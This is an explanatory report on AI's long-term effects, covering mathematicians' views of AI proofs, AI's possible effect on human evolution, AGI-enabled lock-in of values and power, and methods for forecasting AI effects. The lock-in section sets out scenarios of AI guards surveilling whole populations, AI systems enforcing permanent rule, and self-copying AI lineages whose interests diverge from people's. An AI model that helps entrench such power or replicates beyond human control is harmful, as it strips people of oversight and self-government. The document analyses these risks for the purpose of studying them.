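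In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, recalls what he learned from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote down cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that the same procedure always ends in a constant, whatever power he started with. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he met them later. If an AI system had simply told him the answer to his question, he would have missed this useful discovery.

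Even so, Gowers refused to sign. He thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding so they can solve problems. He counts himself among the second group and doesn't want to tell them that their attitude is wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist who also didn't sign, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to solve them.

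Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and thinks useful truths are worth having even if nobody grasps them. He points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. But each part of that proof had a human author who could answer questions about it, while a long machine proof may start out with no such person for any of its parts.

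The two sides are mostly counting different things. OpenAI counts results in its announcements, and Nguyen does too when he welcomes truths that nobody understands. AI has clearly widened mathematical knowledge by that measure. The medallists count what people understand, and they fear that too many results will crowd out the slow work that produces understanding. Gowers cares about both and objects to ranking one above the other. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response on Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds it strange that they blame machines for producing too much when universities have rewarded mathematicians for the same thing for decades.

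The range of questions gets less attention in this dispute. Hao and colleagues left mathematics out of their study, and their explanation for narrowing may not apply there, since mathematicians don't need a large dataset to work on a neglected problem. AI could instead draw them toward questions that someone has already stated precisely, especially famous ones. Deciding what to ask next, or inventing a concept that makes a new question possible, is harder to turn into a benchmark. Tsimerman expects AI to do this too within a few years, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

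It is too early to say how the new proofs have affected understanding, because the stages that Tao considers most valuable are also the slowest. In ten years it should be possible to check whether mathematicians have used the ideas in the Navier-Stokes proof to solve a different problem without AI, and whether a graduate course teaches a version that students can reconstruct. If both have happened, the medallists will have been too pessimistic about results that arrive without explanation. If people still cite the theorem but nobody teaches the proof, the medallists will have been right to fear that results would outpace understanding.

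The supply of young mathematicians may matter more than any single proof. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that many younger researchers wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense, and Bumiller describes fears that they will lose years of work when a company solves their problem first. In the terms of the collapse model, AI has reduced the reward for effort, and how strongly people respond depends on which reward they wanted. Those who came to mathematics to be first have lost much of their reward, while those who came to understand have lost less and resemble the enthusiasts who keep the stock of knowledge from running out.

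A computer-checked proof doesn't decay if mathematicians put off studying it, so a later generation could still recover its ideas. But that would take people with years of training in the field, and universities can train them only while they still have teachers who understand the field.

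## Could AI change human biological evolution?

Genes pass only from parents to children, unlike knowledge, which people can teach to anyone willing to learn it. Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when people who have it leave more children than other people do. AI can therefore alter selection only if it changes who lives long enough to have children or how many they have.

Many of AI's most valuable uses would hardly affect natural selection. For example, people whose cancer is found by an AI system at 75 have already had their children. But a system that saved babies with an inherited heart defect would affect selection, because more of them would grow up and pass the defect on.

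A change in the birth rate caused by AI would lead to natural selection on human genes only if people responded to AI differently from one another and part of that difference was genetic. If AI reduced births by a tenth in every kind of family, the population would shrink, but selection would not make any gene more or less common.

### What wolves suggest about people

In a 2024 paper in The Quarterly Review of Biology, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considered how AI might affect human evolution. He summarises the paper in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He starts with how wolves became dogs. When grey wolves began to hang around humans about 30,000 years ago, people chased away or killed the most reactive ones. The calmer wolves left more pups, so genes for skittishness and aggression became rarer, although nobody had planned to breed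 a pet. Brooks thinks AI could also change people without anyone planning it.

Relying on machines for memory and thinking could affect human evolution. Brooks argues that writing and shared knowledge reduced how much each person had to remember, and that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia as a result. If AI takes over more of this work, brains might shrink further, which would make births safer.

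The argument is incomplete because selection would shrink brains only if people with smaller brains had more children, and relying on a chatbot to remember appointments doesn't lead people to have larger families. Selection could favour smaller heads because they make birth safer, but caesarean sections have already removed much of that advantage in rich countries.

Brooks also compares people and computers to two species that help each other. Such partnerships can become parasitic, and he thinks this has happened with social media platforms, which take time that users need for sleep and for one another. If AI captures attention even more effectively, and people who can't resist it have fewer children, resistance could become more common.

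The other main way Brooks thinks AI could affect human evolution is through "artificial intimacy", technology that imitates friendship or romance. He suggests that our descendants might become warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or that they might feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary. These predictions are nearly opposite. Brooks acknowledges how speculative all of this is and says he wants to start a conversation.

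AI could also affect human evolution through matchmaking and medicine. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, points out that phone apps already influence people's health and choice of partner. A dating app alters selection if it finds partners for people who would otherwise have stayed childless. If it only changes who pairs with whom, each person may have as many children as before.

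### A third of young people have used AI for company

Of the ways AI could change human evolution, companionship has the clearest evidence of having begun. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*. Among those who used AI every day, the figure was 50%.

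Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most of those who used AI as a companion must therefore have had one too. However, after adjustment for other factors, their odds of reporting high loneliness were about 70% higher than those of non-users. If 25 in 100 non-users were very lonely, about 36 in 100 users would be.

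Gallup's researchers can't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explains the link. The 33% figure is also approximate, because in 14 of the 16 countries Gallup did not choose respondents at random, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026).

None of this is evidence about births, because a lonely 16-year-old who talks to a chatbot may still have three children by 35. Most people the respondents' age haven't had children yet, and the youngest respondents won't turn 45 until 2056.

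In a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 31% of American users of AI companions had consulted one about major family matters, such as whether to have children or where to live. The figure doesn't show how many asked about having children or what they did afterwards. To find out whether selection is occurring, researchers would have to follow users and non-users into their forties, count their children, and test whether genetic differences help explain who became a heavy user.

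### Ninety years for a tenth of a standard deviation

Even if companionship does affect births, evolution would be slow. Animal and plant breeders estimate how quickly a trait will change with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the strength of selection, is how far the average parent, counting each parent once per child, differs from the average person. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next.

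Imagine a questionnaire that measures how much people need human company, with an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose that once AI companions are common, people in the lower-scoring half have 1.4 children on average and people in the upper half have 1.8. If each parent is counted once per child, the parents' average score is about 101.5. That is 1.5 points above the population average, so S is 0.1 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation's average rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations, to 100.45.

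At that rate, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3.3 generations (0.1 ÷ 0.03), or about 90 years at 27 years per generation. The average would rise by 1.5 points over that time, on a scale where two people picked at random typically differ by about 17.

This example assumes quite strong selection, since one half of the population has almost 30% more children than the other. Selection would be weaker if a third of people used AI companions, and those users had 20% fewer children than everyone else and scored half a standard deviation lower on the questionnaire. S would then be only about 0.024, and the same 1.5-point rise would take 14 generations, or nearly four centuries. Wolves could change much faster because they go through roughly thirty generations in a century.

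Culture can change faster still, because people learn from friends and strangers as well as their parents. ChatGPT was less than four years old when Gallup did its survey. If growing up with chatbots made people less interested in company, the questionnaire's average could move by several points within twenty years without any change in their genes, and it could move back just as fast.

The speed of AI's development is a reason to doubt that selection will have much effect. The 90-year figure is based on the same pressure acting on more than three generations in a row, but an app that is popular with today's teenagers will probably be gone before their children are old enough to use it. If AI reduces births among people who need little company in one generation, and among people who need a lot in the next, the two changes roughly cancel. Selection could still act steadily on how people respond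 to a feature that outlasts any single product, such as undemanding company at any hour, but nobody knows yet which features of AI will last long enough.

Gene editing could also change human traits faster than selection does. If a fifth of parents used it to raise a trait in their children by half a standard deviation, the average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations in one generation. Editing embryos for a complex trait would be difficult because thousands of genetic variants each contribute a little, but AI could help biologists work out what those variants do. AI may therefore change human genes more by advancing gene editing than by providing companionship. Unlike selection, which happens without anyone's consent, editing would require parents to choose it, and governments could forbid it.

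### Could people and AI become one evolutionary individual?

In these examples, people evolve as they always have, with AI as part of their surroundings. Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier raised a more radical possibility in PNAS in 2025, arguing that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the combination. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) quotes their description of a possible AI system as "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". People would reproduce and supply energy, and AI would be the information hub, according to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025).

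Similar mergers have happened before. The complex cells of animals and plants, called eukaryotic cells, descend from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. Their association was probably loose at first. Then one engulfed or invaded the other, and after that they reproduced together. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have lost most of their genes.

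Rainey explains that selection can act on such combinations only if they differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. The differences must also affect how many offspring each combination leaves. People and their AI systems meet few of these conditions so far.

| Condition | Eukaryotic cell | People and AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations differ | Different cells carry different genes in both partners | Partly met: people use AI differently, but millions share the same few models |
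| The combination reproduces | A dividing cell passes mitochondria to both new cells | Missing: having a child doesn't produce a new AI system |
| Offspring inherit both parts | New cells get copies of both partners' genes | Mostly missing: some children inherit a parent's phone, apps or subscriptions |
| Differences affect reproduction | Cells with faulty mitochondria often die | Unknown |
| Each part needs the other | Neither can live alone | One-sided: AI needs people, but people can live without AI |

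Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a merger between humans and AI in people's growing dependence on AI and in its influence on their education, careers and choice of partner. But dependence isn't enough for a merger. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes this point about human societies, whose members now rely on one another for food, tools and institutions that no small group could provide. A society can become this interdependent without ever producing offspring societies the way a beehive produces new hives.

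A person can also depend on AI without it becoming part of their mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, gives the example of a driver who can't do without a navigation system, even though it remains an external aid. To show that AI had become part of a person's mind, Shi would look for evidence that the two jointly maintain and revise memories over long periods, and concludes that nobody has yet established this.

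### A law that would make AI hereditary

Rainey argues that an outside rule could supply the missing reproduction. His laboratory tested this by putting a red and a green strain of bacteria together in each of 60 small wells. Every two days, researchers kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix, discarded the others, and started two new communities from each survivor. Both strains were still present after 35 rounds. When the researchers instead chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well. The bacteria had no built-in tendency to cooperate, but the rule made whole communities compete as units.

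For people, the rule might be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a device for each child. Families would then pass on both genes and a personal AI system. Rainey expects selection on these human-AI pairs to make each member more dependent on the other, until the law is no longer necessary. He considers such a transition "imminently realizable".

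The law might be quick, but the evolution would not be. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria 70 days, while 35 human generations would take more than 900 years. The copies would also have to preserve differences between families throughout that time. But developers now send the same update to millions of devices at once, and a teenager can switch to a better product whenever she likes. Either would break the inheritance that the argument depends on.

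Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that today's large language models don't reproduce. They persist and change because developers retrain them and keep the improvements. On this account, these models can influence human evolution, but they can't form a new evolutionary individual with people unless either AI systems begin to reproduce as independent lineages, or parents pass them on to their children.

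Independent AI lineages would bring their own problems, because their interests could diverge from ours. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that the danger depends on who controls their reproduction. AI developers decide which models to build on, much as dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies. If AI systems copied themselves in an open environment, selection could favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to people.

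Companies might offer a faster route than families. A firm could encode its routines and training in an AI system, then copy the system to new firms that hired their own staff. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that the market could then select among these combinations of AI and staff, and that the firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. This selection could happen within years because it wouldn't depend on children growing up. But it would spread certain kinds of firm and ways of working, and would change human genes only if it also affected who had children.

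Hochberg says that a merger of people and AI would not necessarily be threatening, since many earlier transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but produced more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. The added complexity and stability would be little comfort to people in that position because, unlike mitochondria, they can care about the autonomy they lose.

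Rainey also worries that a state or religious group could add algorithms to what parents' devices pass on, to steer children towards its own goals. Those children would grow up under its influence within twenty years, long before selection had measurably changed the population's genes.

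## Could AI fix values or power in place for generations?

A religious group that put its doctrine on every child's AI device would still have to trust its later leaders not to change it. Founders die, successors reinterpret the rules, and rivals or rebels sometimes destroy the organisation. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these sources of change. An institution run by AI could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this would be feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would do it.

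### A treaty that needs no successors

Suppose the world's main powers ban a weapon and want the ban to outlive them. They first have to preserve what they agreed. Computers can already store text almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

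But a text doesn't contain answers to questions its writers never considered. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technologies have created. An AGI that had spent years discussing the treaty with the negotiators could store their intentions in far more detail than a text could, and later generations could consult it.

The treaty also needs someone to enforce it. Human inspectors and soldiers have desires of their own, but AI systems might not, if developers solve the alignment problem. The founders would need to solve only a fairly easy version of that problem. Their AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors.

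An AI system that keeps learning might still change its goals. To prevent this, the institution could restart an original copy for every important decision, have copies with different experiences vote, and let copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. Voting works well against random errors but less well against an argument that misleads every copy in the same way, so a very cautious institution might forbid its AI systems to study certain ideas, or even stop all work in philosophy.

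| What the institution has to do | Possible without AGI? | What AGI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the founders' words | Yes, with backups and error correction | Very little |
| Preserve their intentions | Roughly, through writings and precedents | A stored mind that can judge new cases |
| Carry out the rules | Only through people with their own aims | Loyal workers, if alignment succeeds |
| Keep its goals from drifting | Not for long, because people age and change their minds | Resets, supervision and votes among copies |
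| Defeat rivals and rebels | Sometimes, for a while | As many guards and soldiers as it can afford to run |

Finnveden and his co-authors are fairly confident in the first and last rows but less sure about loyalty and drift. In the last row, they also assume that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily. AGI might help someone reach that position, but the argument about stability doesn't show that anyone will.

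### How long can an institution last?

If an institution has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting t years is

(1 − p)^t

and its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended, is about 0.69 ÷ p years.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
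| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a government would need a yearly risk of collapse of about one in 1.4 million. No government has come close to that, so the argument depends on AI removing nearly every cause of collapse, since any that remains limits how long the government can last. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four causes that have ended or transformed governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. If the yearly risk were 1%, split equally among the four, a government would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. That would rise to only 92 years if leaders stopped dying of old age, and to 277 if three of the four causes were removed.

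Immortal dictators may therefore matter less than they seem to. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, while a few very stable regimes changed course mainly when their leaders died.

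A regime could build up its protection in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has a 48% chance of completing seven stages, which take 1,270 years. If it instead faced a 10% risk of losing power every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000.

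Even if each stage lasted longer than the one before, a 10% risk of collapse at every stage would eventually bring the regime down. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, the regime would also have to make each stage safer than the last. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never falling would be about 81%.

### Rivals, rebels and the price of a guard

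Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Japan almost completely suppressed guns for a long period, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

Finnveden and his co-authors answer that a world government would have no foreign rivals, and that rebels have usually needed soldiers or officials to help them or at least stand aside. If AI systems replaced those soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer depend on anyone's consent. The AI could also watch everyone else. In 2022, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times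 the output of the world economy. But computing has become at least six times cheaper per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year after twenty years, and a regime that already controlled all major weapons could probably manage with far fewer guards.

This makes rebellion much harder, but it depends on surveillance that rulers can trust. Yang's work on China suggests that AI trained under repression may misjudge what a frightened population thinks, although such errors matter less if the population has no way to win a rebellion. Finnveden and his co-authors worry most about hacking, because one flaw could spread through a system that controls everything.

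Even without a world government, the distribution of power could become entrenched if defence became much easier than attack. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests this could happen in space, where the distances between stars would protect whoever arrived first. The groups strongest when settlement began might keep their territory indefinitely. This scenario is much more speculative than AI police, because nobody knows what weapons a civilisation with AGI could build.

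### Beliefs that settle without AGI

Less advanced AI might entrench opinions without any ruler planning it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who all consult one AI adviser. The adviser learns from its users' opinions, and the users treat its answers as independent evidence. Each user therefore counts their own opinion twice, once directly and once when the adviser repeats it. With N − 1 users, the group becomes confident of something false if

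(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight that the adviser gives each user's opinion and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives the adviser's, with 1 meaning as much as their own. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4 and the group locks in an error. At 0.05 it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth.

The model probably makes lock-in look easier than it is, because its users never talk to one another and never discover that the adviser is repeating them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking or AI that learns from sources other than people could break the loop. In real conversations with chatbots, they found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out, but also some increases over time. A new version might attract different users or different tasks, so this is weak evidence about users' beliefs.

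Personalised assistants could similarly hold individuals back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that fits its user's past preferences earns trust, gets more use, and so keeps the user tied to those preferences. This result comes from a model, not from observation. The trap has no equivalent of the AGI treaty's guards, so a user who notices it can stop taking the assistant's advice.

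### Surviving and flourishing

If people can lock in some features of society, it matters a great deal which ones. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first of a series of essays, argues that preventing catastrophe is only half of the problem. His model, which he and Philip Trammell set out formally in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), is

expected value of the future = S × F

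Surviving (S) is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century. Flourishing (F) is how good the future will be on average if we do avoid one, as a percentage of the best that people could realistically achieve. As an illustration, MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10%.

**Illustration: what each improvement would be worth**

| | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
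| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Perfect flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| One more point of survival | 81% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.1 points |
| One more point of flourishing | 80% | 11% | 8.8% | 0.8 points |

Nobody can fully solve either problem, so the last two rows are a better guide to what to work on than MacAskill's comparison of 72 with 2, which he emphasises is a 36-fold difference. The ratio in the last two rows is 8, so work on flourishing does more good if the same effort would move F more than an eighth as far as it would move S. MacAskill says that progress on flourishing is probably harder to make, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

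The result also depends heavily on the 10%. If F were 80%, solving either problem completely would gain 16 points.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a low figure by arguing that a very good future is a narrow target. They imagine a hundred billion happy, free people living on a restored Earth with hardly any war or suffering, and argue that this world could still be making a grave mistake without noticing. For example, it might treat conscious AI systems as property. If it gave them votes instead, they could soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. They think questions like this often have no safe answer that every reasonable moral view would accept.

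One proposal treats the value of the future as the product of several factors. A world that scores 0.9 on four factors, such as happiness and freedom, and 0.1 on a fifth averages 0.74, but the product is only 0.07. If each of five factors is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 0.03. About one future in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more, and only about 1.5% are worth at least half that.

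This result depends mostly on multiplying the scores. If a society's achievements partly made up for its failures, as they would if we averaged the scores, good futures would be much more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill also define value through gambles, so if a typical future is worth 10%, we should give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble if the typical future were the happy world just described, and they should use a much higher F. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but find that most of the moral theories they examine support it.

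People can hit narrow targets deliberately. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, since a product of positive numbers is never negative. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely.

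*Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, continues the argument. They want people who care about the far future to work on any decision that could change its expected value by at least one part in a thousand, including decisions about the rights of AI systems and who may claim resources in space. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, suspects that most harmful lock-ins would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been. If so, most of them would already count as existential catastrophes, and priorities would change less than the paper suggests.

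### How the ventilator changed the meaning of death

People's idea of a good society changes as they build new things, whereas engineers knew what they wanted an aircraft to do. Philosophers of technology such as Tsjalling Swierstra and Philip Nickel study this process, which they call technomoral change. One of Nickel's examples, which he takes from the historian of medical ethics Robert Baker, is the mechanical ventilator.

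Before ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped within minutes of each other, so doctors rarely had to ask which one marked death. From the 1950s, ventilators could keep the heart beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors no longer knew whether switching off the machine would kill a patient, and the question became urgent once surgeons could transplant organs. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death. Many countries adopted some version of this definition, but Japan did so only in 1997, and at first only for people who had agreed to donate organs. Some families and religious groups still reject the idea.

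The ventilator made an old concept ambiguous without dictating what should replace it. Different societies then gave different answers, which they could later revise.

Suppose an AI system had been enforcing medical law since 1940, and its founders had told it never to let surgeons take a heart from a living person. That rule would have become hard to apply once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after brain death. The institution could restart the original copy of the AI, explain ventilators to it and ask whether such a patient was alive, but the founders had no settled view for it to remember. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that it can be hard to tell drift from a proper response to new information, and say that an institution afraid of drift could avoid new dilemmas by halting technological progress.

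Storing values exactly doesn't settle what they mean in a changing world, though it could still determine who decides. The AI judge might give an arbitrary answer and enforce it everywhere permanently, ending the kind of disagreement and revision that followed the ventilator. *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that inventions may eventually run out, and then no new technology would make people rethink their concepts.

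### Do early effects fade?

Most attempts to shape the distant future have failed. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) says that the effects of our actions tend to "wash out", often within years. AI might change this by letting dictators live indefinitely. But new technologies have often upset the balance of power, and AI could produce many of them quickly. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he describes lock-in as a weak point in his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

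MacAskill replies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a long period of change doesn't have to continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He also thinks some early choices have already lasted, such as the liberal values in the American Constitution, which have survived in modified form for over two centuries. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, he gives a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He thinks predictable effects are less likely, though he gives no figure, but still more likely than an event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, which he puts below 1%.

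The roulette comparison shows that past change is weak evidence against future stability, but it gives no reason to expect change to stop this century. The 50% figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. Another commenter makes a better point in MacAskill's favour, which is that preventing extinction also has lasting effects only if humanity doesn't die out soon afterwards. If settling other planets would make our survival permanent, it might make our institutions permanent too.

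The case for persistence is much stronger over one or two centuries. People have built many durable institutions without AI. An institution with a 0.5% yearly risk of ending has a 61% chance of lasting a hundred years. A government that used AI to cut that risk to 0.1% would raise its chance of lasting that long to 90%, even if it never came near lock-in on cosmic timescales.

### Who would keep the future open?

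Even if some values could last, it isn't clear who should choose them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that utilitarian and longtermist assumptions dominate the study of existential risk, although most people don't share them. They consider this undemocratic because the field often speaks for all of humanity.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that is in a good position to find a very good future, rather than choosing a final destination. Such a society would have little risk of catastrophe, keep many options open and let better arguments win over time. He compares this to giving a teenager a good education before she knows what she wants to do.

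This is more modest than designing a utopia, but it still favors some values over others. *Viatopia* lists material abundance among the things that would help any society, while *No Easy Eutopia* grants that on some religious and conservative views, growing wealth and technology undermine a virtuous life. A community that already believes it knows the right way to live also has little reason to value keeping options open. Still, people who disagree about which future is best can often agree that no single group should choose for everyone, and that agreement may be enough to start with.

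Enforcing even that agreement could be dangerous. To stop anyone from locking in their values, an authority might need to inspect every large data centre and overpower any government that refused. It would then have most of what it needed to lock in its own values. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a safety measure with this kind of lasting effect, a strong world government that prevents bioterrorism but makes society permanently more authoritarian. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest designing institutions so that they can be changed only in a few approved ways, such as by democratic vote.

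MacAskill and Assadi prefer measures that spread power or buy time. They would keep any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, temporarily ban claims on resources in space, and require governments to renew major treaties explicitly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the series' essay on practical steps, describes its proposals as only potential actions at this stage.

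A renewal clause can also fail if the body it limits becomes too powerful to remove. Suppose a treaty gives one body control of the world's most powerful AI and expires after twenty years unless its members renew it. By then the body may be able to monitor its critics, pay its supporters and defeat any army that tries to make it step down. The deadline protects people only if some members have kept enough power of their own to refuse renewal.

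## How can claims about effects decades away be tested?

The drafters of a twenty-year treaty on AI have to guess how powerful the body it limits will become, because by the time they know, they may be unable to limit it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission on motor cars early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Governments could still have shaped almost everything about cars then, but nobody knew that suburbs would one day depend on them.

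Even a rough idea of what AI will do by 2050 would therefore be useful now, and researchers have four main ways to get one.

### Analogies, models, experts and stories

| Method | Example | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical analogy | Factory electrification | Whatever set the pace of the earlier technology will also set AI's | Another comparison gives another answer |
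| Calibrated model | Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations | Relationships in past data will continue | A small error in one number grows over decades |
| Expert forecast | A survey of economists | Experts know something that past trends don't reveal | Experts share habits of thought, and nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then |
| Written scenario | *AI 2027* | Each event leads to the next as described | Added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely |

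Comparing AI with electric motors suggests that change will take decades, while comparing it with smartphones suggests about ten years. An analogy is easier to test if it explains the pace of change. If factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they had to reorganise, then new firms, which have nothing to reorganise, should benefit from AI sooner than old ones. Researchers could check that within a few years by surveying firms.

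A model can get the causes right and still miss by decades. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computing it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the available computing was growing once better algorithms were included. The date then follows from

years to wait = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

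According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right that more computing would drive progress, but her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Misjudging how fast computing grows could produce an error that large. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computing as was available in 2020. Reaching that level would take 30 years if the supply grows 2.5-fold a year, 20 years if it grows fourfold, and 12 years if it grows tenfold.

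Scenarios have a different weakness, which is that each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11% chance of coming true. A scenario can still be tested if it includes numerical predictions, as *AI 2027* did in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped to write the scenario, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. These grades mostly cover AI's abilities, revenue and computing, and don't yet test the scenario's most important claim, that automating AI research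 would lead to superintelligence within about a year.

### What economists expect by 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains unusually specific forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents made forecasts first using everything they believed about AI, then assuming that AI progress by the end of 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid.

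In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

| Economists' median forecasts | Recent figure | 2050, overall | 2050, after rapid progress |
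|---|---|---|---|
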